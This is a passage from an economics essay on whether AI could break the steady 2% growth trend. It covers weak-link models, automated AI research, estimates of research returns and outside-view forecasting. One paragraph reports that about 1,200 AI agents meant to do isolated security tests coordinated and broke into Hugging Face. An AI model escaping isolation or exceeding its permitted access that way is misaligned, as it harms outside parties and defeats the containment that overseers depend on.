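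Jones and Tonetti also give an approximation that connects Φ to the automation rate. In it, halving that rate alone lowers Φ to about 0.57 and long-run growth to 1.3%, slower than today. If people's own improvement made up for the missing growth, Φ would be about 0.77 and growth would settle near 3.4%. The forecast of acceleration therefore depends heavily on an uncertain measurement of the automation rate and on what else has been driving growth.

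Their other simulation assumes that machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, where they improved 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people did. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. With this simulation's Φ of about 2.06 and starting growth of 4.2%, a simple hyperbolic equation like Roodman's would reach infinity in about 22 years. Weak links delay this to about 40 years.

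The infinity only shows that the model leaves something out, as with Roodman's curve. The dates are also too early, because the simulated economy starts with growth of 4.2% a year, while the real one was growing at about 2%. If the change began now, the economy would follow the same path some years later. Jones and Tonetti regard their two simulations as extremes and expect the real path to combine elements of both.

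The estimates changed between versions. The machines' lead was at least 5 points a year in Jones and Tonetti's January draft and at least 3 in March. Jones's February slides put income in 2060 at 19% above the old trend if past patterns continued, and his May slides put it at 15%. The May slides also raised the fast simulation's growth rate in 2040 to 13%. The conclusion that growth would accelerate slowly at first did not change.

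Conversable Economist, written by the managing editor of the journal that published Charles Jones's essay, concludes from the essay that AI will have a modest effect on growth for at least a decade or two. That fits the slow simulation but not the fast one, and the essay calls an acceleration "distinctly possible". In his slides, Jones says he believes AI will change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020. He also warns that weak links delay benefits more than harms, because damage to a single link can cause a disaster.

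### Objections to the weak-link model

In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) accepts the model as an account of past growth but doubts that it will persuade anyone who expects AI to be different. He points out that the model's building blocks would have been familiar to a growth economist ten years ago. He discusses the January draft, but the features he criticises remain in the March draft.

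In the model, a new idea improves machines at every task by the same percentage. Coey objects to this assumption, expecting firms to aim their research at bottlenecks, where an improvement is worth most. Jones agrees that firms have this incentive, noting that weak links earn high returns because they are scarce. But firms have had the same incentive throughout the period since 1950, so the historical rate of automation already includes the results. The objection implies faster growth only if AI makes such research more effective than it used to be. This research can take a long time even when the potential reward is large, as engineers' two decades of work on self-driving cars show.

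Coey also proposes treating AI as additional labour. Firms could then do each task with people, ordinary machines or digital workers, and could add digital workers by investing instead of waiting for the population to grow. In Jones and Tonetti's terms, a digital worker is already a kind of machine, so a third category wouldn't by itself change the results. The results would change if digital workers could do tasks that other machines can't, or if firms could add them much faster than they have added other equipment. The slow growth of the human workforce would then limit the economy much less.

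His objection to the model's fixed parameters has more force, because a fairly small change can alter the outcome. Jones and Tonetti assume that ideas become harder to find at the pace that Bloom and his co-authors measured. In the formula for research given earlier, this corresponds to *k* = 3. Coey suggests that AI could help scientists find and combine earlier work and choose better experiments. If that lowered *k* to 2, Φ in the private business simulation would rise from 0.95 to about 1.4, and growth would eventually explode instead of settling at a stable rate. Coey has only anecdotes to suggest that AI is having such an effect, and he acknowledges that it is early. (He adds that the model can't represent feedback within AI research, because it doesn't distinguish ideas about AI from other ideas.)

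He also raises the possibility that people and AI will do many bottleneck tasks together. In the model, a better computer can raise people's wages but doesn't make them better at the tasks they still do. If AI helped a nurse or an electrician work faster, it would strengthen the weak links. The historical estimate of −0.1% baseline growth suggests that earlier machines gave little such help. But halving the automation rate raises the estimate to 1.1%, which is consistent with substantial help, so the uncertainty about ChatGPT's answers affects this objection too.

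Coey concedes that suggesting extensions is far easier than building a model that includes them. Peter McCluskey, who writes the blog Bayesian Investor, wouldn't change the model much. He thinks it would produce the growth he expects, at least 30% a year by 2040, if it used his assumptions about the timing of automation. Jones and Tonetti give examples of work that will probably need people for several decades, including rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. McCluskey predicts that by about 2030 machines will outperform people at whichever of these tasks economic growth requires.

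He overstates his case when he argues that σ stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human labour, since a shortage of energy would limit total output through the same equation. But machines can build power stations, whereas they can't quickly add skilled adults to the workforce, so the energy limit could rise much faster than the labour limit.

McCluskey is also right that data ending between 2017 and 2023 would show little effect from recent AI. His evidence for the 2030 date is weaker. He relies mainly on a METR graph of the length of tasks AI systems can complete, along with other tests of cognitive ability. He assumes the same pattern will hold for physical work, citing two papers on robot dexterity. But robots that demonstrate dexterity are still far from doing nearly every essential physical task at a price employers would pay, and in Jones and Tonetti's model the last few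 tasks to be automated hold back explosive growth.

McCluskey replies that some of those tasks, such as caring for dementia patients or playing professional sport, don't matter for expanding production. They may not matter for making robots and power stations, but GDP also counts nursing and teaching. If people keep doing that work while almost everything else becomes cheap, it will account for a growing share of spending and slow the measured growth of the whole economy.

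## How AI could break the trend

Nurses and electricians limit output in the weak-link model because an economy can't produce more of them quickly, as it can with machines by investing part of its output. If machines could replace labour in general, the economy could use its output to expand every input, including the equivalent of workers, and the supply of people would no longer limit growth. AI might also break the trend by automating AI research, since each improvement would then help to produce the next.

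### Machines that replace labour in general

When an economy adds machines but not workers, each new machine normally adds less output than the last. Under the textbook assumption that capital earns about a third of income, an economy that doubles its machines but not its workforce produces only about 26% more, yet has twice as many machines to maintain and replace. Eventually all investment goes to replacing worn-out equipment, and output per person grows only as fast as technology improves.

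That changes if machines can do all the work. Doubling the machines then doubles output, because production needs nothing else, so output *Y* is proportional to capital *K*:

*Y* = *A* · *K*

Capital here includes every machine, building and computer, and *A* is the output that one unit of capital yields in a year. Suppose people invest a share *s* of output and a share δ of capital wears out each year. Capital then grows by *sY* − δ*K* a year. Dividing by *K* gives the growth rate of capital, which is also the growth rate of output:

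*g* = *s* · *A* − δ

If *s* is 0.2, δ is 0.05 and *A* is 0.4, growth is 0.08 − 0.05, or 3% a year. If *A* is 1.6, growth is 0.32 − 0.05, or 27%.

Full automation alone is therefore not enough for explosive growth. Machines would also have to do more work for what they cost. Even if machines did everything, with an *A* of 0.4 the economy would grow only about as fast as world output does now. Growth of 10% would need an *A* of 0.75. A $25,000 server with an *A* of 0.4 does $10,000 worth of work a year and pays for itself in two and a half years. With an *A* of 1.6, it would do $40,000 worth of work a year and pay for itself in seven and a half months.

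Growth also depends on the investment rate and on how quickly capital becomes obsolete. With *A* at 0.4, an economy could still grow by 27% a year if it invested 80% of its output, though people would have little left to consume. If a fifth of all capital became obsolete each year, an *A* of 1.6 would produce growth of 12% instead of 27%.

How high *A* could go depends largely on what it costs to run an AI system that can replace a worker. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu examined this in a review of the arguments about explosive growth, summarised in Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI*. They assume that computation costs no more than it does today and that an AI worker needs about as much of it as a human brain uses. An economy would then spend much of its extra income on AI workers, and the effective workforce would grow at double-digit rates. But they say the amount of computation an AI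 worker would need is very uncertain.

Erdil and Besiroglu give two more reasons to expect faster growth. The first is that digital workers could have ideas, which would restore the link between output and the number of minds that Davidson uses to explain the acceleration before 1880. The second is that rapid automation can produce a temporary burst of growth even if weak links remain. In the earlier example where machines perfected tasks worth 95% of costs, output rose by 261% at σ = 0.3. Spread over ten years, that gain would add almost 14% a year, and growth would then fall back.

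Erdil and Besiroglu find that standard growth models, with either constant or increasing returns to scale, often predict explosive growth by default once AI can do most or all tasks. Most of their review deals with objections to this prediction.

The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, accepts that AI's abilities might explode but considers these growth forecasts a trivial result of the chosen equation. Once labour drops out of the equation, the forecast depends on the exponent on *K*. If the exponent is exactly 1, growth is steady. If it is lower, growth fades, and if it is higher, output eventually becomes infinite.

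This objection matters more for the distant future than for the next decade or two. With *A* at 1.6, *K* starting at 1 and a power of 0.9, output would at first grow by 24% a year, and still by 18% once the stock of machines had increased tenfold. With a power of 0.7, growth would fall from 19% to 8% over the same tenfold increase. The right power depends on how heavily production relies on land, minerals and other things that investment can't easily multiply, and it can't be worked out from the equation itself.

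In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, a debate between Besiroglu and the economist Matt Clancy, Clancy warns that simplifications harmless in a model's original setting may be harmful elsewhere. Besiroglu responds by citing the double-digit growth of countries that were catching up with richer ones. That growth shows that an economy can build factories, roads and power stations very quickly, but it doesn't show that the leading economy could invent new things to build as quickly.

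### AI that does AI research

Automated AI research could supply the improvement in machines that the *AK* model needs. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) examine whether this automation could compress years of AI progress into months or less, which they call an intelligence explosion. They focus on software because a company can use a better AI model for research almost at once, whereas new chips and data centres take years to build. Davidson is a co-author, along with Korinek and senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, so the paper is not an independent check on Davidson's earlier work.

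Chan and colleagues estimate how many automated researchers a company could run. OpenAI's computers can generate about 10 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) a day. In one test, AI models used about 500,000 tokens on research tasks that lasted up to eight hours. Dividing the two gives 20 million researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million if the estimate could be off by a factor of ten. The leading AI companies employ thousands of human researchers. However, the estimate assumes that every available chip is used for research, leaving none for customers, and that an expert-level AI would need no more computing power to run than today's systems.

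A huge workforce would not by itself make progress accelerate, because ideas also become harder to find. The return to research effort, *r*, measures the balance between the two. It is the number of times effective AI research labour doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. To double the workforce once, cumulative effort must therefore grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*). So each doubling takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much research as the one before, but twice as many effective researchers are doing it. The time it takes changes by a factor of

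2^(1/*r*) / 2 = 2^(1/*r* − 1)

At *r* = 1.5, each doubling takes 0.79 times as long as the last, so progress speeds up. At *r* = 0.8, each takes 1.19 times as long, so progress slows down. Small differences in *r* soon add up. In this table, the first doubling takes a year.

| *r* | Time for each doubling, relative to the last | Length of the tenth doubling | Total time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
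| 0.8 | 1.19 | 4.8 years | 25 years |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1 year | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 4.2 months | 6.3 years |
| 1.5 | 0.79 | 1.5 months | 4.4 years |
| 1.9 | 0.72 | 19 days | 3.4 years |

Ten doublings multiply the effective workforce by about a thousand. If *r* stayed above 1 forever, the workforce would become infinite at a finite date, as in Roodman's equation for world output. Physical limits on computation mean that *r* must eventually fall below 1, but nobody knows how much progress would come first.

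### Estimates of *r*

In 2025, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated *r* from the history of three areas of AI research, with central estimates ranging from 1.2 to 1.9. They used the number of different authors who had published in each area as a proxy for research labour, and measured progress by the fall in the computing power needed to train a system to a given standard. The 90% range is 1.07 to 3.21 for language models, 0.73 to 2.09 for computer vision and 0.38 to 2.71 for the third area, so only the range for language models lies entirely above 1. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) lists other published estimates, including a central value of 0.83 for computer chess.

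These estimates could be too high because computing power grew rapidly in the same period. Some software improvements work well only in very large models, so some of the gains attributed to software may have depended on more chips. The estimates could also be too low, because they mostly leave out improvements that developers make after a model's initial training. Author counts could bias the estimates in either direction, since people in neighbouring fields also contribute ideas.

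Chan and colleagues calculate how fast progress might accelerate by combining Ho and Whitfill's averages with a recent estimate that software improvements double training efficiency every 4.5 months. If AI did all the research, *r* stayed the same and no other limit applied, the pace of progress would increase tenfold in about 17 months. A year's progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

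One of the averages behind this result implies, oddly, that doubling research labour makes progress 2.6 times as fast. Economists usually assume that progress less than doubles, because researchers duplicate one another's work. With this average, each doubling in the calculation takes 76% as long as the last. The simpler formula above, which makes progress proportional to labour, gives 82% for the same *r* of about 1.39, and the tenfold speed-up then takes about 23 months. The choice of average therefore changes the timing by half a year, which matters much less than the uncertainty about whether *r* exceeds 1.

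### Why the feedback does not yet sustain itself

Ho and Whitfill's estimates help predict what would happen after full automation, but people still do much of the work in AI research. Tom Cunningham and eight other economists analyse partial automation in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). They call an acceleration self-sustaining if progress keeps getting faster without growth in human labour or other outside inputs. For that to happen, a 1% improvement in technology must raise the speed of further discovery by more than 1%.

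Existing ideas help researchers find new ones, but studies of past software progress suggest that this effect is too weak to break the trend on its own. AI strengthens it by also supplying research labour. Chan and colleagues, citing Cunningham and co-authors, say that the productivity gains from automation have not yet reached the threshold, but that gains from newer systems are probably approaching it.

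Even when *r* is high, the feedback can be too weak to sustain itself if AI supplies only part of the research labour. Suppose AI and human researchers can replace each other freely, and AI supplies a share θ of their combined effective labour. A 1% improvement in AI then adds only θ% to that labour, so the feedback sustains itself only if θ · *r* is greater than 1. AI would have to supply more than two thirds of the labour if *r* were 1.5, and more than 83% if *r* were 1.2. If *r* were 0.8, even full automation would not be enough. Anthropic reports that AI completed 26% of its research and development work with only high-level supervision in August 2026, but that figure does not directly measure θ, because it counts work done rather than the labour AI adds.

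Because this example allows free substitution, it also leaves out weak links within research. If a person still had to choose the right experiment, unlimited help with code would soon stop making much difference.

### Experiments and training runs

Researchers test most ideas by training models, which takes computing power. A company with a thousand times as many researchers but no extra chips might have far more ideas than it could test. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how easily research labour can replace computing power.

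Their answer depends on how large experiments have to be. If small experiments remain useful, labour and computing power can substitute for each other, and a software-driven explosion remains possible. If experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest models, the two become complements, and the explosion does not happen. More efficient software would not solve this by itself. It lets each experiment run on less computing power, but it also makes the largest models more powerful, so useful experiments have to grow with them.

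Chan and colleagues consider the question open. Researchers can already predict some properties of large models from very small ones, and automated researchers might get better at this. But small experiments can miss problems that appear only at full scale. We can't tell which matters more from data on four companies, most of them young.

Training also takes time. The longest runs now last three months or more, but the tenth doubling at *r* = 1.5 in the table above takes only six weeks. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) calls the time for one pass through the feedback loop its generation time, and proves that progress can't become infinite at a finite date unless this time shrinks towards zero.

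AI progress could accelerate even if each new generation took the same time to develop. Suppose every generation takes three months, and successive generations improve AI by factors of 2, 4, 8 and 16. AI would be 1,024 times better after a year, though improvements that large would need their own explanation. Companies may also be able to shorten the time between generations, for instance by improving an existing model instead of training a new one, but nobody knows by how much.

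Ord also objects that many of the usual models describe growing efficiency but not growing intelligence. In those models, the same chips run more and more copies of a researcher who never becomes more able. He thinks such models give something like a lower limit on what could happen, because AI could also work on making itself more intelligent.

### Efficiency and capability

Tadepalli tries to separate capability, the share of AI research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of research that a given amount of computing power produces on those tasks. An intelligence explosion needs both to improve. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit the pace of research. If only capability improves, the same computing power has to cover more tasks, and the supply of automated labour doesn't grow.

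Each kind of progress therefore has its own *r*, and both must exceed 1. Tadepalli estimates that AI has recently become about 2.5 times as efficient each year, while the number of research staff has grown about 2.4 times a year. Dividing the logarithm of the first factor by that of the second gives an *r* of 1.07, barely above the threshold. The 2.5 figure combines four estimates. The one that best matches the quantity in his model is based on the falling price of running freely available models that reach a fixed score on a science test. Used alone, it would give an *r* of about 1.4, with a 90% range of roughly 0.5 to 2.2.

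The estimate for capability is much higher, at 3.45. Tadepalli bases it on METR's measure of the longest tasks that AI completes half the time, with length defined as the time a skilled person needs. This length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and he attributes 46% of its growth to software. He infers from the lengths of METR's 96 test tasks that each doubling automates about 60% of the work that people still do. This inference assumes that length alone determines whether AI can do a task, and that research work is distributed across task lengths in the same way as METR's tasks. But a five-minute decision about which project to abandon could be harder to automate than a week of programming.

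Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations, choosing each input at random from a plausible range. Both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of them. He warns against treating this figure as the probability of an intelligence explosion, since it only reflects how much the published evidence varies. He is more confident that efficiency is the main obstacle, because it had the lower return in 80% of the simulations.

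His model leaves out the computing power that experiments need, which makes an explosion look easier than it might be. It also counts AI with better research judgement than any person only as a gain in efficiency, and it never allows full automation, both of which could make an explosion look harder. The result suggests that the outcome is still undecided, and that cheaper automated researchers may matter more than a longer list of tasks that AI can do.

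### From better AI to higher GDP

An intelligence explosion inside an AI company would add little to GDP until customers adopted the improved AI. Displaced workers would then need other jobs, and if demand grew, someone would have to build more chips, data centres and power stations. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that even superhuman AI might not speed up technological progress much, because scientists would still have to run experiments, manufacturers would need specialised materials, and regulators would have to approve the results.

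Financial Express' *$44 trillion US economy by 2030?* reports that Anthropic's extreme scenario reaches growth of 15% a year by assuming that AI repeatedly improves itself and that businesses quickly hand over nearly all knowledge work to AI. Even under these assumptions, which most economists would call extreme, growth would be half of Davidson's threshold for explosive growth.

*GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of AI automation, connects more of these steps. Investors pay for chips and better algorithms, which let AI take over more tasks. This raises output, part of which is reinvested. Users can change assumptions about technology, people's preferences and obstacles to investment. The default elasticity of substitution between tasks is about 0.61, so the model includes weak links.

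Even so, it produces very fast growth before automation is complete. Epoch AI reports that yearly growth can exceed 20% when AI has automated only 30% of economically useful tasks, and that growth above 30% requires automating about 50 to 70% of them. Its researchers write that this surprised them.

As a rough calculation, suppose labour is the only input apart from AI, and tasks that account for 30% of costs become infinitely productive. With σ at 0.61, output rises by a factor of about 1.75 under the weak-link formula. If all the displaced workers move to the remaining tasks, those tasks also get 43% more labour, and the total increase in output is a factor of about 2.5. The growth rate then depends on how long the change takes.

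| Time taken to automate 30% of tasks and move the workers | Extra growth per year |
|---|---|
| 5 years | 20% |
| 15 years | 6% |
| 30 years | 3% |

Predictions of explosive growth depend most on the assumed speed of change. Electrification took about four decades to bring large gains. If AI took as long to automate 30% of tasks, this part of the increase would be only a few percentage points a year. It would reach double digits only if automation and the movement of workers both happened within about a decade.

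### Five conditions for double-digit growth

Ben Moll and Alex Imas reject forecasts of explosive growth, but unlike many economists who do so, they expect AI to become very capable. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026), they write that an explosion in AI's capabilities is already happening and will continue. They accept that standard growth theory allows the economy to double every year. But they think growth above 10% is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, and Moll has joined a bet against growth of 15% in any year up to 2033.

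Moll and Imas consider growth of 4 to 5% a year a much more reasonable baseline, though they don't call it a forecast. At 4.7%, people would be twice as rich in 15 years. At 16.6%, they would be ten times as rich in 15 years and a hundred times as rich in 30. Moll and Imas suggest that people who think about these income levels first will choose lower growth rates. But growth of 4 to 5% would still break the trend if it lasted, so their argument against double-digit growth doesn't support a forecast of 2%.

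According to Moll and Imas, double-digit growth requires all of the following:

1. AI automates work quickly and throughout the economy.
2. People keep spending heavily on the things that AI automates.
3. Someone buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
4. AI-driven cyber incidents don't destroy economic value.
5. AI automates research, and technology advances explosively.

A list like this can make an outcome look less likely than it is. Five independent conditions, each with a 70% chance, would have only a 17% chance of all holding. But these conditions are not independent, because AI that could automate research would probably also be better at automating other jobs and defending computer networks. Some of the conditions are also stricter than double-digit growth requires.

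AI may not have to automate the whole economy to break the trend. In GATE, automating 30% of tasks is enough for growth of 20%. This is a good reply to doubts about how much of the economy AI can automate, but it doesn't address how quickly that could happen, for the reason given with the rough calculation. A critic of Moll and Imas would still have to explain why firms would adopt AI within years instead of decades.

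The condition about spending is the hardest to answer. In *What will be scarce?*, Imas argues that as automated goods become cheap, people will spend more of their income on things they value because a person provides them. He expects workers to follow that spending, as they once moved from farms into factories and offices. Land and other scarce inputs could also absorb a growing share of income.

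Suppose AI automates goods that account for half of all spending. Their output grows by 20% a year, and the output of everything else grows by 2%. Total growth starts at 11%. But if the two groups combine as in the weak-link model, with σ at 0.5, the automated goods account for only 31% of spending after five years, and total growth falls to 7.5%. After ten years, they account for 16% of spending, and total growth is 5%. Double-digit growth lasts less than two years, even though output of the automated goods keeps growing by 20% a year.

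The best reply is that automation wouldn't stop at half of spending. If AI kept taking over services that people had provided, the automated share of spending could stay high even as the share going to each previously automated product or service fell. This argument holds for most tasks in accounting or transport, but not for services that people want only from another person. The outcome therefore depends partly on tastes, which better technology can't change directly.

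*Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, another of Imas's essays, quotes an older worry about buyers: Martin Ford's argument that mass production must decline once automation takes away the jobs that gave its customers their income. But selling output creates income for somebody. If that income goes to the owners of machines, they can spend it or build more machines, and in the *AK* model, investing more raises growth. Governments could also tax the owners and pay everyone else.

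So automation need not cause a permanent shortage of demand, but demand could still fall for some years if owners saved their income without investing it. Firms that expected few customers might put off building new capacity. For now, AI companies are willing to invest. Chan and colleagues note that the leading ones are spending a larger share of US GDP than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme combined. But they are spending because they expect future customers, and could cut back quickly if those customers didn't appear.

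Cyber incidents are a real danger. Chan and colleagues describe how roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents, which were supposed to complete security tests in isolation, coordinated and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. But defence is largely digital too, so AI could speed it up as much as it speeds up attacks, at least where companies don't take weeks to install a fix. Incidents would also have to be frequent to keep growth low. If output grew by 15% a year for ten years, and one attack permanently destroyed a tenth of it, average growth would still be 13.8% a year. An attack could more plausibly end rapid growth by making governments or firms stop using AI for important work.

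AI might break the trend even if automated research doesn't cause an explosion throughout technology. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* finds that automating only 13% of tasks is enough for fully explosive growth in a model where research and production reinforce each other. That figure assumes that σ is 1, so nothing that people do can become a bottleneck. The column treats bottlenecks as important, but it shows that automation can overcome them if it spreads to new tasks fast enough. How fast it can spread is again unknown, and Chan and colleagues say that nobody has data on which research tasks will remain hard to automate.

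The *AK* example requires an even smaller technological change. Growth of 10% required an *A* of 0.75, less than twice the value that gave 3%. Machines could become that much more productive without an intelligence explosion, so the example relaxes the condition about research. But it also assumes that machines already do all the work, which is the strictest form of the condition about economy-wide automation.

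## How to weigh a trend against a causal model

The growth record supports a forecast near 2% a year, while several economic models of AI allow much faster growth. Psychologists have found good reasons to start a forecast from past cases, but they found them in situations with many similar cases.

### How the outside view earned its reputation

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo, who studies business strategy, set out the outside view in a 1993 paper on planning. Kahneman had once joined a team in Israel writing a school course on decision making. Its members expected to finish in 18 to 30 months. Kahneman then asked one of them, an expert on curricula, how similar teams had done. The expert recalled that about 40% had given up and that none had finished in less than seven years. He had known this when he made his own estimate but hadn't used it. The team took eight years.

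Experiments on planning also support this. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk, summarises some in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* (2010). People who planned their Christmas shopping in detail expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, while people who only named a date expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished about three days before. Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before, as they said they usually did.

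Philip Tetlock, another psychologist, studied forecasts of world events. In the 1980s, he noticed that highly respected analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the Cold War was going, and he wondered what the word "expert" meant (Harford, 2026, *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*). He later helped run forecasting tournaments, whose most accurate participants became known as superforecasters. A 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and her colleagues measured how well people could tell events that would happen from events that wouldn't. Superforecasters did this 300 days ahead as reliably as regular forecasters did 60 days ahead (Hindustan Times, *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*).

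That is a large advantage, but it concerns events less than a year away. People who forecast such events soon learn which of their methods work, whereas nobody has had that kind of practice with growth rates in 2050.

To extrapolate a trend, a forecaster needs many similar past cases and a process that has not changed. Yudkowsky compares this situation to drawing another ball from a barrel after many similar draws. A student's essays also meet both conditions, because the same habits produce them all and the next one resembles the earlier ones about as closely as they resemble one another. Next year's growth in a rich country meets the conditions fairly well, but the economic effect of machines that could replace most human labour meets neither, because no economy has had such machines.

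A commenter under Yudkowsky's essay describes the outside view as Bayesian reasoning (revising probabilities in proportion to the evidence) that deliberately ignores some evidence to compensate for flawed judgement. Ignoring evidence is worthwhile when people use it badly and past cases are a good substitute for it. Both conditions held in the planning experiments. For AI, there is plenty of reason to suspect people's judgement, but past cases are a much worse substitute.

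### Which past cases AI belongs with

Forecasters often disagree about which past cases resemble the one they are predicting. Yudkowsky calls this kind of argument "reference class tennis". One blogger grouped predictions of runaway AI progress with beliefs in the coming of a new world, which he said had always been wrong. Hanson compared AI to farming and industry, each of which began a faster era of growth. Yudkowsky answered that, if he had to choose a comparison, he would compare self-improving AI to the origin of life and to the start of human design. He complained that whatever happens, somebody will be able to say afterwards that it resembled the right precedent.

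Economists and AI researchers have the same dispute. In a 2023 Asterisk debate about AI that could do most or all human work, Matt Clancy compared AI to electricity, industrial chemistry and computers, which transformed daily life without visibly changing American growth. Tamay Besiroglu compared it to the farming and industrial revolutions, after which growth was much faster. Clancy accepted that growth had accelerated before, but noted that historians don't usually attribute those accelerations to a sudden influx of intelligence. Given AI with that ability, Clancy gave a 10 to 20% chance that growth would run at ten times its past rate for at least a decade, and Besiroglu gave a 65% chance.

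Hanson defends the outside view more moderately than his critics sometimes suggest. In the comments under Yudkowsky's essay, he says that inside and outside views lie on a continuum and differ in the kind of concepts a forecaster uses. Outside views rely on visible features that have proved useful in many settings, such as how fast an economy doubles, while inside views rely on concepts about hidden workings, such as "intelligence" and "self-improving", and on longer chains of inference. Hanson asks people who use these inside-view concepts to say what they leave out and to examine how well earlier forecasters did with them. He also cites the years he spent discussing Yudkowsky's arguments as evidence that he wasn't trying to end the discussion.

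Yudkowsky accepted that last point but had in mind a 2008 post in which Hanson warned readers to expect "excuses" for why the next change of growth era would be an exception to the pattern. That warning treats objections as symptoms of bias before anyone has made them. Yudkowsky proposed listing the underlying events without their labels and asking how much we can learn from them about the case at hand. He thought the invention of agriculture, described this way, teaches us very little about self-improving AI.

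Hanson is right that long arguments about unfamiliar mechanisms have often failed, and forecasters should discount them accordingly. But forecasts based on reference classes should also be judged by their track record. Superforecasters earned theirs on hundreds of questions that were later resolved, and nobody has a comparable record of predicting a change in growth era from two or three earlier changes.

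Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, thinks the term "outside view" has become misleading. In *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021), he lists what people around him meant by it: forecasting from a reference class, extending a trend, averaging several methods, deferring to experts, correcting for a suspected bias, and distrusting anything that sounds like science fiction. By his estimate, only about 20% of uses involved a reference class. In the other cases, people were crediting a method with experimental support that belonged to a different one. One reviewer of the essay still found the broad distinction useful and objected to banning the words. Kokotajlo conceded that a milder rule, asking people to say which method they mean, would be very sensible.

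The milder rule separates three methods within the argument from steady trends. Extending 2% growth is trend extrapolation from a large amount of good data. Comparing AI with electricity is an analogy based on a handful of cases that differ in many ways. Counting failed alarms uses a reference class, but one with only three completed cases. Even the extrapolation requires a partly causal explanation of why growth in output is the right trend to extend, rather than growth in what AI systems can do.

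### What 150 years without a break imply

Laplace's rule, applied earlier to failed alarms, can also turn the growth record into a probability, if we again start by treating every possible yearly chance of a break as equally likely. After *n* years without a break, the chance of getting through another *m* years without one is

(*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1)

With *n* = 150 and *m* = 10, this is 151/161, or 93.8%, so the chance of a break in the next ten years is about 6%. That 6% includes lasting slowdowns as well as lasting rises, whether to 4% or to 30%.

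To use the rule, we have to assume that the yearly chance never changes, that one year's outcome doesn't affect the next, and that we know nothing else relevant. The rule's starting assumption is also odd, because it treats a yearly chance between 50 and 60% as just as likely as one between 0 and 10%. A common alternative starting assumption, named after the statistician Harold Jeffreys, gives more weight to rates near zero and lowers the answer to about 3%.

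The choice of what to count matters more. This table gives the chance of a break in the next ten years, estimated from different records. The first two rows use Laplace's rule, and the other two use the average frequency of shifts between growth eras, counting the shifts to farming and to industry.

| What one counts | Breaks so far | Chance in the next ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Years of steady growth in the leading economy | 0 in 150 | 6% |
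| Years since AI research began in 1956 | 0 in 70 | 12% |
| Years since 10,000 BCE | 2 in 12,000 | 0.2% |
| Doublings of world output since 10,000 BCE | 2 in 15.5 | 5% |

(The last row assumes that world output keeps growing by 3% a year, and it relies on Roodman's doubtful figures for ancient output.)

Estimates based on the same two changes of era differ by a factor of about 30, depending on whether we measure history in years or in economic growth. Hanson measures it in doublings of the economy. That choice is reasonable, but it relies on a causal theory that a larger economy reaches the next big innovation sooner.

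AI Impacts examined 37 trends, such as the size of ships and the power of explosives, to see how often individual technologies have jumped ahead of their own trends. It found ten events that each brought more than a century of progress, at the previous pace, all at once. About a third of the trends contained at least one such jump. The researchers had partly chosen trends in which they suspected jumps, so a third is best read as an upper limit.

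Large jumps in technology are therefore uncommon but not extremely rare, which is some evidence against Hanson's view that innovation is rarely lumpy. But they are little evidence about the chance of a break in economic growth. For example, nuclear weapons released thousands of times more energy per unit of weight than earlier explosives, yet growth in output per person did not change.

### When a model explains the trend

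A causal model deserves more trust if it also accounts for the years when nothing unusual happened. In the Asterisk debate, Clancy described a simple one from the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones. Inventing enough new technology for 2% growth requires people to complete every task on a long list. Each year the tasks take 1% more hours because ideas get harder to find, but machines also take over 1% of the tasks, and the people who did them move to the rest. The remaining tasks then have 1% more workers for 1% more work, so growth stays at 2%.

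This reproduces a century in which automation continued and growth did not accelerate. It also tells us what would have to change. Suppose machines took over 5% of the remaining tasks each year. The rest would gain 5.3% more workers for 1% more work, and progress would speed up by about 4% a year. After ten years growth would have risen from 2% to 3%. If machines took over 20% of the remaining tasks each year, growth would reach about 17% after ten years, with people still doing 11% of the original tasks. (Both calculations assume that displaced workers can do any other task immediately, so the real increases would be smaller.)

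Clancy and Besiroglu agreed that explosive growth would probably need either complete automation or much faster automation than before, but disagreed about whether AI will bring it. Besiroglu argued that earlier machines each automated a small segment of production and needed expensive changes elsewhere, whereas a sufficiently general AI could take over many tasks at once. Clancy pointed out that firms' incentive to automate bottlenecks is not new and has not raised growth before.

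A model of this kind makes the choice of reference class less arbitrary. If AI takes over one or two percent of tasks a year, it belongs with electricity and computers, and the old trend is a good forecast. If it takes over 20% a year, neither is a close comparison, and their failure to change the trend matters much less. The model can't predict which will happen, but researchers can look for evidence about the speed of automation long before growth changes.

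### Two groups that could not persuade each other

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 89 superforecasters and 80 AI experts for a tournament on long-term risks. One question was whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in any single year before 2100. At first the median superforecaster put the probability at 5% and the median AI expert put it at 25%. Participants then read one another's arguments, and the organisers rewarded them for predicting the other group's answers. By the end, the superforecasters' median had fallen to 2.5%, while the experts' median was still 25%.

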